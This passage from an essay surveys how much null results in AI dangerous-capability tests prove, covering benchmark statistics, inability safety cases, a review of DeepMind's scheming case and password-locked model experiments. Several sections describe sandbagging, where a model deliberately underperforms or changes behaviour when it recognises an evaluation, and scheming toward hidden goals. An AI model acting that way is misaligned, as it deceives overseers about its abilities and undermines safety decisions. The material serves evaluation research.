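*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. A company could use this measure to limit how often people may prompt the model. The paper also notes that unsafe responses with a probability of one in a million will usually go unseen if testers collect, say, ten responses per prompt.

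Real models behave like this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single response to each, generated without randomness. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most reliable of the five on this test, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

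This experiment measured how reliably the models refuse, not what they are able to do, but the arithmetic of rare successes is the same. Some of the increase may also come from errors by the automated judge that scored the responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests, even if every response were harmless. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's responses, since it flagged none for 82% of the requests.

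### How far a null result should change one's mind

An upper bound shows which success rates fit the data, but we need the likelihood ratio to work out how much less worried to be about a capability. This ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent.

Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of the test registers the capability when the model has it, and *q*₀ the chance that it registers the capability when the model does not. For *n* independent runs that all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

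Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The odds we should give the capability after the test are the odds we gave it before, multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the null result doesn't change the odds, and the closer Λ is to 0, the more the result counts against the capability.

Suppose the museum's staff gave a 50% probability that the model could revive the program, and that the scoring software never mistakes a failure for a success, so *q*₀ is zero. If "can revive the program" means a success rate of 10%, the ratio after 50 failures is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. If it means a success rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.61 and the probability falls only to 38%. For a rate of 0.1%, it falls to 49%. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the test showed anything because they have different success rates in mind.

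A small *q*₀ hardly affects a null result, because 1 − *q*₀ stays close to 1, but it can greatly weaken the evidence from a success. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. If the test never gives a false alarm, a positive result proves that the patient has the condition. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, the probability that a patient who tests positive has the condition drops from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that probability only slightly, to 4.5%. Testers should therefore worry about false alarms when they rely on a single success and about sensitivity when they rely on failures.

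### Which rates a benchmark can settle

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to work out when a null result is worth having. (In red-teaming, testers act as attackers.) The paper deals mainly with benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts) and the harm rate (the share of prompts that get a harmful response). Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model has a worrying harm rate *p* with the hypothesis that it has a lower, acceptable rate *rp*. Kaur mostly sets *r* at one half, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

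AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. The table shows what it means if none of them gets a harmful response. The first three columns follow Kaur. The last column replaces the acceptable rate with zero, which is closer to testing whether a model has a capability at all.

| Worrying rate, *p* | Chance of a null result at that rate | Odds fall by a factor of (compared with half the rate) | Odds fall by a factor of (compared with zero) |
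|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 186 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 1.05 |

A null result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a success rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.57% in every row because it depends only on the number of prompts.

Kaur derives a boundary from this. Suppose that the evidence must multiply the odds by some factor τ or less, and that nobody can afford more than *N* independent trials. A null result can then do the job only if the harm rate is above roughly

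*p*_min = −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With 100,000 trials, *r* at one half and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. Kaur proves that some feasible number of prompts is enough for rates above the boundary, but none is enough for rates below it. Kaur does not say that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. If a danger does lie below it, Kaur advises people to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

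Budget limits how low a success rate testers can find strong evidence against. They may be able to afford a hundred thousand short questions, but probably not a hundred thousand attempts at a task that takes the model a day. If they can afford only 50 attempts and all of them fail, the odds of a given success rate fall at least tenfold only if that rate is 4.5% or higher, even when the alternative is a rate of zero.

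For rare harms, comparing *p* with zero instead of with half of *p* only halves the number of prompts needed, which makes little difference when a benchmark is a thousand times too small. A finer comparison takes many more prompts. Cutting the odds of a 1% rate tenfold takes 458 prompts if the alternative is half that rate, and about 2,300 if it is nine-tenths of it.

Kaur's encouraging null result would be strong evidence for the safer hypothesis, but a model that fits that hypothesis would seldom produce it. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 520 prompts without a harmful response only 7% of the time. Tests for a capability that may be missing altogether avoid this problem, because a model without the capability fails every attempt.

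Kaur also calculates the harm rate at which a null result carries as much evidence as one harmful response, which is about 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below that rate the single harmful response is the stronger evidence, and above it the null result is, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. But Kaur notes that at any rate above about 0.27%, a single harmful response also favours the lower rate, because one would expect to see more. At a rate of 1% one would expect about five harmful responses in 520, and at 0.5% between two and three. A null result therefore outweighs a harmful response that points the other way only at rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

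None of this applies to whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. Kaur points out that a reproduced success nearly settles that question, and that the remaining doubt depends on the chance of a false alarm.

Benchmarks do worse at comparing two models than at limiting the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another half that, Kaur finds that AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time, and the largest of eight benchmarks, with 2,100 prompts, 59% of the time. For an 80% chance, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. (The eight are a mixed bag. Kaur counts the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, for example, which measure whether a model refuses too much.)

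The formula also applies when an expert spends days trying to get a model to do something, changing tactics along the way. Suppose this kind of campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a model with the worrying property and 10% of the time against one without it. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model has the property ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why Kaur wants testers to look for methods that discriminate between the two hypotheses. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failure would not change the odds. If it succeeded 90% and 85% of the time, five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure at 90% and 10%.

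The success rate of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how strongly their failure suggests that a model lacks the capability. To work that out, testers need to know how often attacks succeed on models that have the capability and how often they succeed on models that don't. Measuring the first rate requires a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Testers must also count a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last.

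These limits apply only to prompts like the ones testers used. Herschel objected on the same grounds when other authors extended Bradley's limit from Gamma Draconis to all the stars. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 messages from real users and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. Most of those users were not attackers, so a benchmark could still closely resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

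### Failures that come in clusters

Both of Kaur's theorems assume that trials are approximately independent, but benchmarks often include many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so a tenth refusal adds little evidence to the first nine.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If prompts come in families of *m*, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a family agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement, then the effective sample size is

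*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With families of 25 prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, they would count as about 21, one for each family.

The correction is rough. It gives the right allowance for the scatter of an average, but Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of prompts into the exact formulas for zero events. If the harm rate is 1%, the chance of a null result is 0.5% with 520 independent prompts and 21% with 153. Under the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends and which lets the harm rate vary from family to family, it is about 8%. So clustering makes a misleading null result about fifteen times as likely, rather than the forty times implied by using the reduced number.

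The museum's 50 attempts are a more extreme case. They are 50 trials of whether the model can revive one chess program, but they are closer to a single trial as evidence about old software in general, because whatever makes that program hard to revive affects every attempt.

It can be unclear whether a published rate applies to prompts or to responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, according to which four out of 328 prompts got a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a harm rate per prompt of between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, and the rate per response is more relevant to users. One of the four prompts went wrong in about half of its responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to work out the overall rate per response.

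If a model detects that it is being tested and decides to fail, all of the trials share one cause. Kaur argues that running more trials then adds nothing to the evidence that one decision provides. The distinction between random and systematic error no longer holds in this case.

### Searching for rare outputs

According to Kaur, the boundary would move if someone found a testing method whose required effort grows more slowly than 1/*p* as harm gets rarer. With ordinary sampling, an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to see. Angell and colleagues have a method that avoids this for testers with access to the model's internals.

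Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses much more often, and sample from the altered version. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a response, that response counts for a thousandth. On average, this gives the correct rate for the original model. They estimated harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

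Needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples does not prove that the number needed grows more slowly than 1/*p* in general. The comparison with ordinary sampling used 10,000 responses per request, so it provides little evidence about the estimates' accuracy at rates far below one in 10,000. But the method's own samples are not drawn at the original model's harm rate, so Kaur's impossibility result does not cover them.

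Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses instead of relying on random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. If a search finds one harmful response with a probability of one in ten million, the model's harm rate for that prompt is at least one in ten million, with no confidence level needed. The method searches the tree of possible responses, steering towards branches that look harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. In one example, ordinary sampling at a low randomness setting found nothing harmful and so gave a lower bound of zero, although harmful responses turned up at a higher setting.

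Both methods are better at finding rare harm than at showing that there is none. The total that Nazeri and colleagues compute can only grow as the search continues, and a search that finds nothing does not lower the upper bound. If the altered model of Angell and colleagues produces no harmful responses, the original may still produce harmful responses of a kind that the alteration did not make more likely. The testers would need far fewer trials, but they would rely on a new auxiliary assumption.

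### Tests designed to show absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) treats absence as something testers have to demonstrate. The testers name a threshold success rate, *p*₀, and presume that the model's rate is at least that high. They may declare the capability absent only if the results would be improbable for such a model.

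With a threshold of 5% and the usual 95% confidence, 59 straight failures are enough to clear a model. But a model with a true success rate of 1%, comfortably below the threshold, would fail all 59 trials only 55% of the time, so the test would often not clear it. If the testers instead run 93 trials and allow one success, they keep the same confidence and clear the model with a 1% rate 76% of the time.

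Testers can also use a sequential test, in which they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it is extreme enough in either direction. If they are weighing a rate of 5% against a rate of 1%, each failure shifts the odds slightly towards the lower rate, and one success cancels about 39 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that, for a model that lacks the capability, their sequential procedure can cut the average number of trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantees. This saving has to come from longer tests that allow some successes, because no stopping rule can clear a model in fewer than 59 trials at a threshold of 5%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail 40 times in a row 13% of the time, so a test that cleared it at that point would be wrong too often.

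A sequential test fixes its stopping rule in advance. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues say that people who audit AI systems often look at only 10 to 50 cases and decide midway which to examine and when to stop, which violates the assumptions of the classical tests. An unbroken run of failures is more robust to this than most results. Testers can stop whenever they like and the upper bound on the success rate still holds, because a model with a higher rate would still have needed the same unlikely run of failures. The bound no longer holds if they see a success, change the test and restart the count.

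Testing for several dangerous capabilities at once also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one. If a model is at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. At a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed for each capability from 299 to 528.

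Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Anyone can do a rough version of this check. For example, if all 50 trials in an evaluation failed and someone cites this as evidence that the model's success rate is below 1%, the evaluation needed about 250 more trials.

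*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats danger as a level on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of a rate of success, and lets the sensitivity of the tests vary along that scale. The testers estimate how dangerous the model is by taking the highest level that any test detects. The probability that they miss everything above some threshold is e⁻ˢ, where *s* is the sensitivity added up between the threshold and the model's true level. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic, since (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small.

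In one example from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5, the AI model eventually reaches level 10, and the tests are equally sensitive throughout. The testers miss the crossing a little under 10% of the time. If the testing thins out above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to build harder tests, they miss it about 40% of the time. If the threshold also lies in the thinly tested region, they miss it more than 80% of the time. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they assume that there are no false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. Still, the example shows how a long list of null results can be uninformative if most of the tests are at levels that nobody was worried about.

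### How much evidence is enough

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using an upper bound as a conservative estimate of the true rate can backfire once the number goes into a further calculation. Suppose the museum has tested one model 50 times without a success, and another 1,000 times with ten successes. The upper bounds are 5.8% and 1.7%. Anyone who read these as success rates would conclude that the first model was more capable, although only the second has ever got the program running. Drug regulation has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, which can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

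Winkler and his colleagues prefer that people state what they believed before the test and use all of that information. They add that supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions. After the museum's 50 failures, two standard starting points give chances of 1.9% and 1.0% that the next attempt succeeds.

Kaur's way of setting the threshold τ also starts from prior beliefs. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if the probability that it is dangerous, times the first cost, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the second. This means that the odds of danger after the test must be no higher than 1/*L*. Those odds are the prior odds, *O*₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the null result has to bring the ratio down to

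τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

If a mistaken release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, and danger and safety seem equally likely beforehand, τ is 0.01. With Kaur's comparison of a harm rate with half that rate, reaching this threshold takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

The prior odds matter as much as the losses. Someone who uses the same losses but starts with odds of one to a thousand gets a τ of 10. Even a likelihood ratio of 1 satisfies that, so they would release the model without testing it. They might be right, but even if they had run the test and published a null result, it would have contributed nothing to their decision.

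## What must be assumed to get from a failed test to a missing capability

The rule of three accounts only for bad luck. It assumes that a model able to get the 1983 chess program running would have done so in some of the museum's 50 attempts, but that also depends on the compiler, the one-hour limit and much else. The museum's argument is that if the model has the capability and assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₖ all hold, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. It never succeeded, so either it lacks the capability or at least one of the assumptions is false.

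Logic alone cannot determine which. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the staff need a reason other than the 50 failures to believe each assumption.

### Duhem's thesis

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. He argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of hypotheses used to make the prediction.

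One of his examples is a null result. The physicist Franz Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam of polarised light crossing its own reflection in a certain arrangement should produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if intensity depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis also predicts no bands.

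Duhem still thought experiments were useful. A physicist who blames the hypothesis is trusting all the other assumptions, so the conclusion is only as justified as that trust.

There is no general rule for deciding which assumption is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, they again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein later explained the orbit.

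Separate evidence about each assumption can settle the matter. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to judge an illness from its symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. The museum's staff can sometimes examine the parts separately, as a watchmaker does. They can check the compiler by compiling another program, and the scoring software by giving it a game they know to be legal. If both work, the 50 failures are stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. It is much harder to check separately whether the model was trying.

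Being unsure of an auxiliary assumption does little harm if the test would work well under every plausible version of it. In Elliott Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), an imaginary company tries out a tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. The test misses three of the patients and correctly clears 998 of the healthy people, so a negative result is about 333 times as probable for a healthy person as for a patient. A rival company's test misses ten patients and clears 995 healthy people, for a ratio of about 100. Someone who tests negative without knowing which of the two tests the clinic used can still conclude that the result is at least about 100 times as probable for a healthy person as for a patient.

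### What more runs cannot fix

Testers of AI models seldom know their error rates this well. Let *s* be the probability that the elicitation works, meaning that the prompts, tools and set-up would allow a capable model to succeed. If it works, each run succeeds with probability *p*. If it doesn't, every run fails. A capable model can then produce a null result because the elicitation failed, or because the elicitation worked and the model was unlucky *n* times in a row. The total probability is

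P(null result | capable) = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of runs *n* increases, but the first does not depend on *n*, so the total cannot fall below 1 − *s*.

If *s* is 0.8, a capable model has at least a 20% chance of producing a null result, while a model without the capability is certain to produce one. The null result therefore favours absence by at most 5 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should still give a probability of at least 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, that the capability is present.

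The table shows how quickly doubt about the elicitation weakens the museum's result. The figures are based on a 10% success rate for a capable model and even odds, before the test, that the model has the capability.

| Probability that elicitation works, *s* | 50 failures favour absence by | Any number of failures favours it by at most | Lowest possible probability that the capability is present |
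|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 to 1 | no limit | 0% |
| 0.99 | 66 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 18 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4.9 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

With *s* at 0.8, another 4,950 runs would improve the museum's ratio from 4.9 to 5. In Kaur's example, a mistaken release was a hundred times as bad as a delay, so the decision to release needed a ratio of 100 to 1. The staff can't reach that by running the test again unless they are at least 99% sure of their elicitation.

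The same reasoning applies to the other assumptions, and small doubts add up. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is only 77%. A null result is then at most 4.4 times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present.

The formula understates the evidence for absence when bad elicitation makes success rarer but still possible. Suppose that poor prompts cut the success rate from 10% to 1%. With *s* at 0.8, 50 failures would favour absence by about 8 to 1, and 300 failures by about 100 to 1. Only faults that make success impossible, such as a missing compiler, put a hard limit on this evidence.

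A different test can also help where repeating the same one can't. Suppose a second team builds its own set-up and also has a 20% chance of getting the elicitation wrong, independent of whether the first team did. Two null results can then be up to 25 times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. If both teams copied the same set-up, the second result would add almost no evidence.

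The numbers also illustrate Duhem's point, because a null result lowers confidence both that the test works and that the model has the capability. Suppose the staff are 80% sure that their elicitation works and 50% sure that the model has the capability. After 50 failures, those figures fall to 67% and 17%. If they had instead been 95% sure of the capability, perhaps because the model had already revived several similar programs, the same failures would leave them 80% sure of the capability but only 18% sure of the elicitation. Followers of Tycho and of Copernicus could disagree about the missing parallax in the same way without either side making a logical mistake.

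### The assumptions in an inability argument

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or its user tries. Developers can use it in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It breaks down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims about particular threats, then about test tasks that stand in for those threats, and finally about the model's scores on those tasks. In one threat, the model helps a person without cybersecurity skills attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The paper lists the evidence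 for each step and the "defeaters", or ways the step could fail.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its method, testers work out which capabilities the harm would require, choose tasks to measure them, run the tasks, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Balesni and colleagues note that testers rarely carry out all these steps explicitly.

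Both arguments assume that there is no untested route to the harm. The museum's model might fail to adapt the old source code but succeed in writing an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine. For familiar kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues ask for threat modelling that draws on recognised experts and is reviewed by outsiders, although governments may keep some methods of attack secret. They don't think testers can foresee new kinds, so they want the developer to watch for them after release and be ready to revise the safety case or take the model offline. For new kinds of attack, the developer therefore relies on detecting untested routes rather than assuming there are none. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might occur before the developer responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Balesni and colleagues say there is no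 agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete.

The tasks must also be no harder than causing the real harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets the strict condition that success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. The museum's one-hour limit violates this condition if real users can leave the model running all weekend. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software developers who might attack the infrastructure company that employs them. They already know the network, so a model's failure to scout it from outside would be weak evidence about the danger.

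Goemans and colleagues ask for expert judgement, and for experiments that measure how people at different skill levels perform, to show that their tasks are suitable. They warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. They also reason that a model that can't enable the simplest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible if the model's skills build up in roughly the same order as a person's. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can rely on this for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm in ways that don't require the tested skills. Goemans and colleagues also offer no evidence for their claim that they have identified every relevant aspect of the test tasks.

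The amount of elicitation needed depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept a limited effort if the threat comes from amateurs. For sophisticated attackers, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until avoidable failures disappear and further work brings little gain, and then to show the records to independent reviewers. Even so, a government might use a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough that a model below it would still fall short of causing serious harm if an attacker improved it somewhat. Like the margin for error in a detection limit, this allowance is enough only if it is larger than the hidden improvement.

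Inferring a missing capability from a failed test also assumes that the model tried to pass. A model is sandbagging when it performs below its real ability in a test, whether because it was trained to, was instructed to or chose to. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging strategically. That assumption is less safe now that the *Singapore Consensus* reports models recognising evaluations and changing their behaviour.

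Balesni and colleagues suggest that developers could show that a model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor it for signs that it intends to sandbag, or train it on examples of good performance so that it can't easily hide its ability. The first approach can be circular, because a developer can't assume that a model is unable to sandbag while testing it for the capabilities that sandbagging requires.

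Training on examples works only if the examples suit the model. Suppose a model is best at solving physics problems by simulation, but all the examples use exact equations. The training could steer it away from its best method and make it look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can supply examples of attacks that humans have not yet discovered. The template by Goemans and colleagues also treats insufficient effort by testers and sandbagging as the only important sources of poor elicitation, but gives no evidence for this.

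Finally, the test conditions must match the conditions of use, which can conflict with the need to avoid false positives. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model being tested on whether it can discover new software vulnerabilities may simply look up a known answer if it has internet access. If testers cut off the internet, the test no longer resembles the situation of real attackers, who are online. Balesni and colleagues think some mismatch is unavoidable and expect it to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks. They recommend larger and more varied sets of tasks, open to criticism from outside experts.

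### An inability argument under review

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that a model with harmful goals of its own could cause severe harm only if it had stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning a usable understanding of its own circumstances. The company tested for both and argued that the model fell short.

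*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. It considers whether the failures were more likely if the model lacked the capability than if it had it, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. It leaves numbers out of its main findings because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

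Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also understand its situation and still fail because it lacked persistence or skill with the tools. Most tests took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory over several sessions.

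The reviewers found that the null results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use. They reached similar verdicts on stealth.

 

The reviewers also compared the argument with practice in other industries, where a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, even if every assumption held.

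One response is to depend less on the null result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that builds on DeepMind's but relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. Many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own are less serious for this safety case. One unresolved objection is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the model a stealth capability it lacked in the tests.

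### Do tests only ever set a lower bound?

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can set an upper bound on what a model can do. Their objection applies even to diligent testers, because the formula above requires a value for *s*, and testers can't count the elicitation methods they haven't thought of. They may believe that *s* is 0.99 when it is really 0.5, and the null result would be the same either way.

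Barnett and Thiergart give further reasons for doubt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that no tester had found. Testers of such a model would have to get close to its true limit, not just elicit more from it than human attackers could.

The best reply is that every null result in science depends on assumptions that might be false. When Bradley put a limit on the parallax of Gamma Draconis, he had just discovered one unsuspected effect in his own measurements and could not rule out others. His limit was still correct. If the possibility of unknown errors made null results worthless, astronomers could have learned nothing from his.

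Unknown elicitation methods matter only if somebody finds and uses them. A company worried about amateurs over the next six months needs to assume that they won't outdo its specialists in that time. It can gather evidence about this, for example by watching what the public does with similar models. Inferring a capability from a success also requires assumptions because, as Gekker and colleagues note, a model may solve a problem by remembering a solution from its training data.

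Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers might be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, and Balesni and colleagues accept that nobody has yet confidently met many of the assumptions in their own scheme. Both groups would give weight to a null result if its assumptions were well supported. They disagree about whether anyone can support the assumption of adequate elicitation for a model that might act on its own. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a research problem, while Barnett and Thiergart think it may have no solution as long as testers can only observe behaviour.

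Researchers also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, except where publication would help attackers, and to justify them to outside experts. If the experts find the justification inadequate, development should stop. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". Testing should go ahead even without such a justification, but nobody should then use the results to argue that a model is safe. Goemans and colleagues see value in imperfect safety cases, because writing down the argument makes it more rigorous and shows people where they disagree.

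Two people who accept the 17% figure from the earlier example could still disagree about whether to release the model if they disagree about who has to prove their case. When a capability could kill thousands of people, it is hard to justify removing safeguards if there is a 17% chance that the test missed it.

Galileo stated his assumption that the star was as big as the Sun, but he had no independent way to check it. Testers of AI models are better placed to check their assumptions about elicitation, because they can try their methods on cases where they already know the answer, as the company in Sober's example did.

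## Experiments with capabilities planted in advance

A positive control is a test subject known to have what the test is meant to detect. If the test fails to detect it there, a null result on any other subject means little. Galileo could have checked his telescope in a similar way, using a lamp of known size. A lamp one centimetre wide spans only 0.4 arcseconds from five kilometres away, but if it were bright enough, his telescope would have shown a disc several arcseconds wide. Knowing the lamp's true width, he would have had reason to doubt that the discs he saw when looking at stars showed their true size.

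The computer museum's simplest positive control would be a model that has already got the chess program running elsewhere. If that model also failed all 50 attempts, the staff would look for a missing compiler or a fault in the scoring software. But a model that readily shows its ability is a poor check on elicitation. For that, the staff need a model that they are certain can revive the program but that doesn't do so by default. They can then measure how often their prompts, tools and training bring the ability out, which lets them estimate *s*, the probability that the elicitation works, instead of guessing it.

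### Password-locked models

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that testers missed, too few for a systematic study. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore created such cases by training language models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is there. The experiment measures how much of it testers can bring out without the password.

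The elicitation method they studied was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, such as worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones.

Four of the five tasks used existing language models with about seven billion parameters, from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. The models had to write short programs, solve competition mathematics problems, answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and explain the mistake in a piece of code. The weaker models they imitated came from the Pythia family. The fifth task was a toy problem that involved applying a chain of simple functions to a row of four digits. It was small enough for the researchers to train models on it from scratch.

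Greenblatt and colleagues kept a fifth of the problems in each of the four main tasks for the final measurement. The score was the share of these that the model got right, and the ceiling was the locked model's score when it had the password. A convenient way to express recovery is as a share of the gap that the lock created:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without it).

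If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, the testers have recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

### What fine-tuning recovered

On tasks with long answers, training a model many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

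For the code critiques, training on reference critiques never brought the locked model up to its ceiling, however many it saw, probably because it could not imitate them well. Training it instead on critiques from the model it had learned to copy brought its score very close to the ceiling. A tester of a real model can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which style of answer would suit the hidden ability.

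Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their ceilings, even with more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

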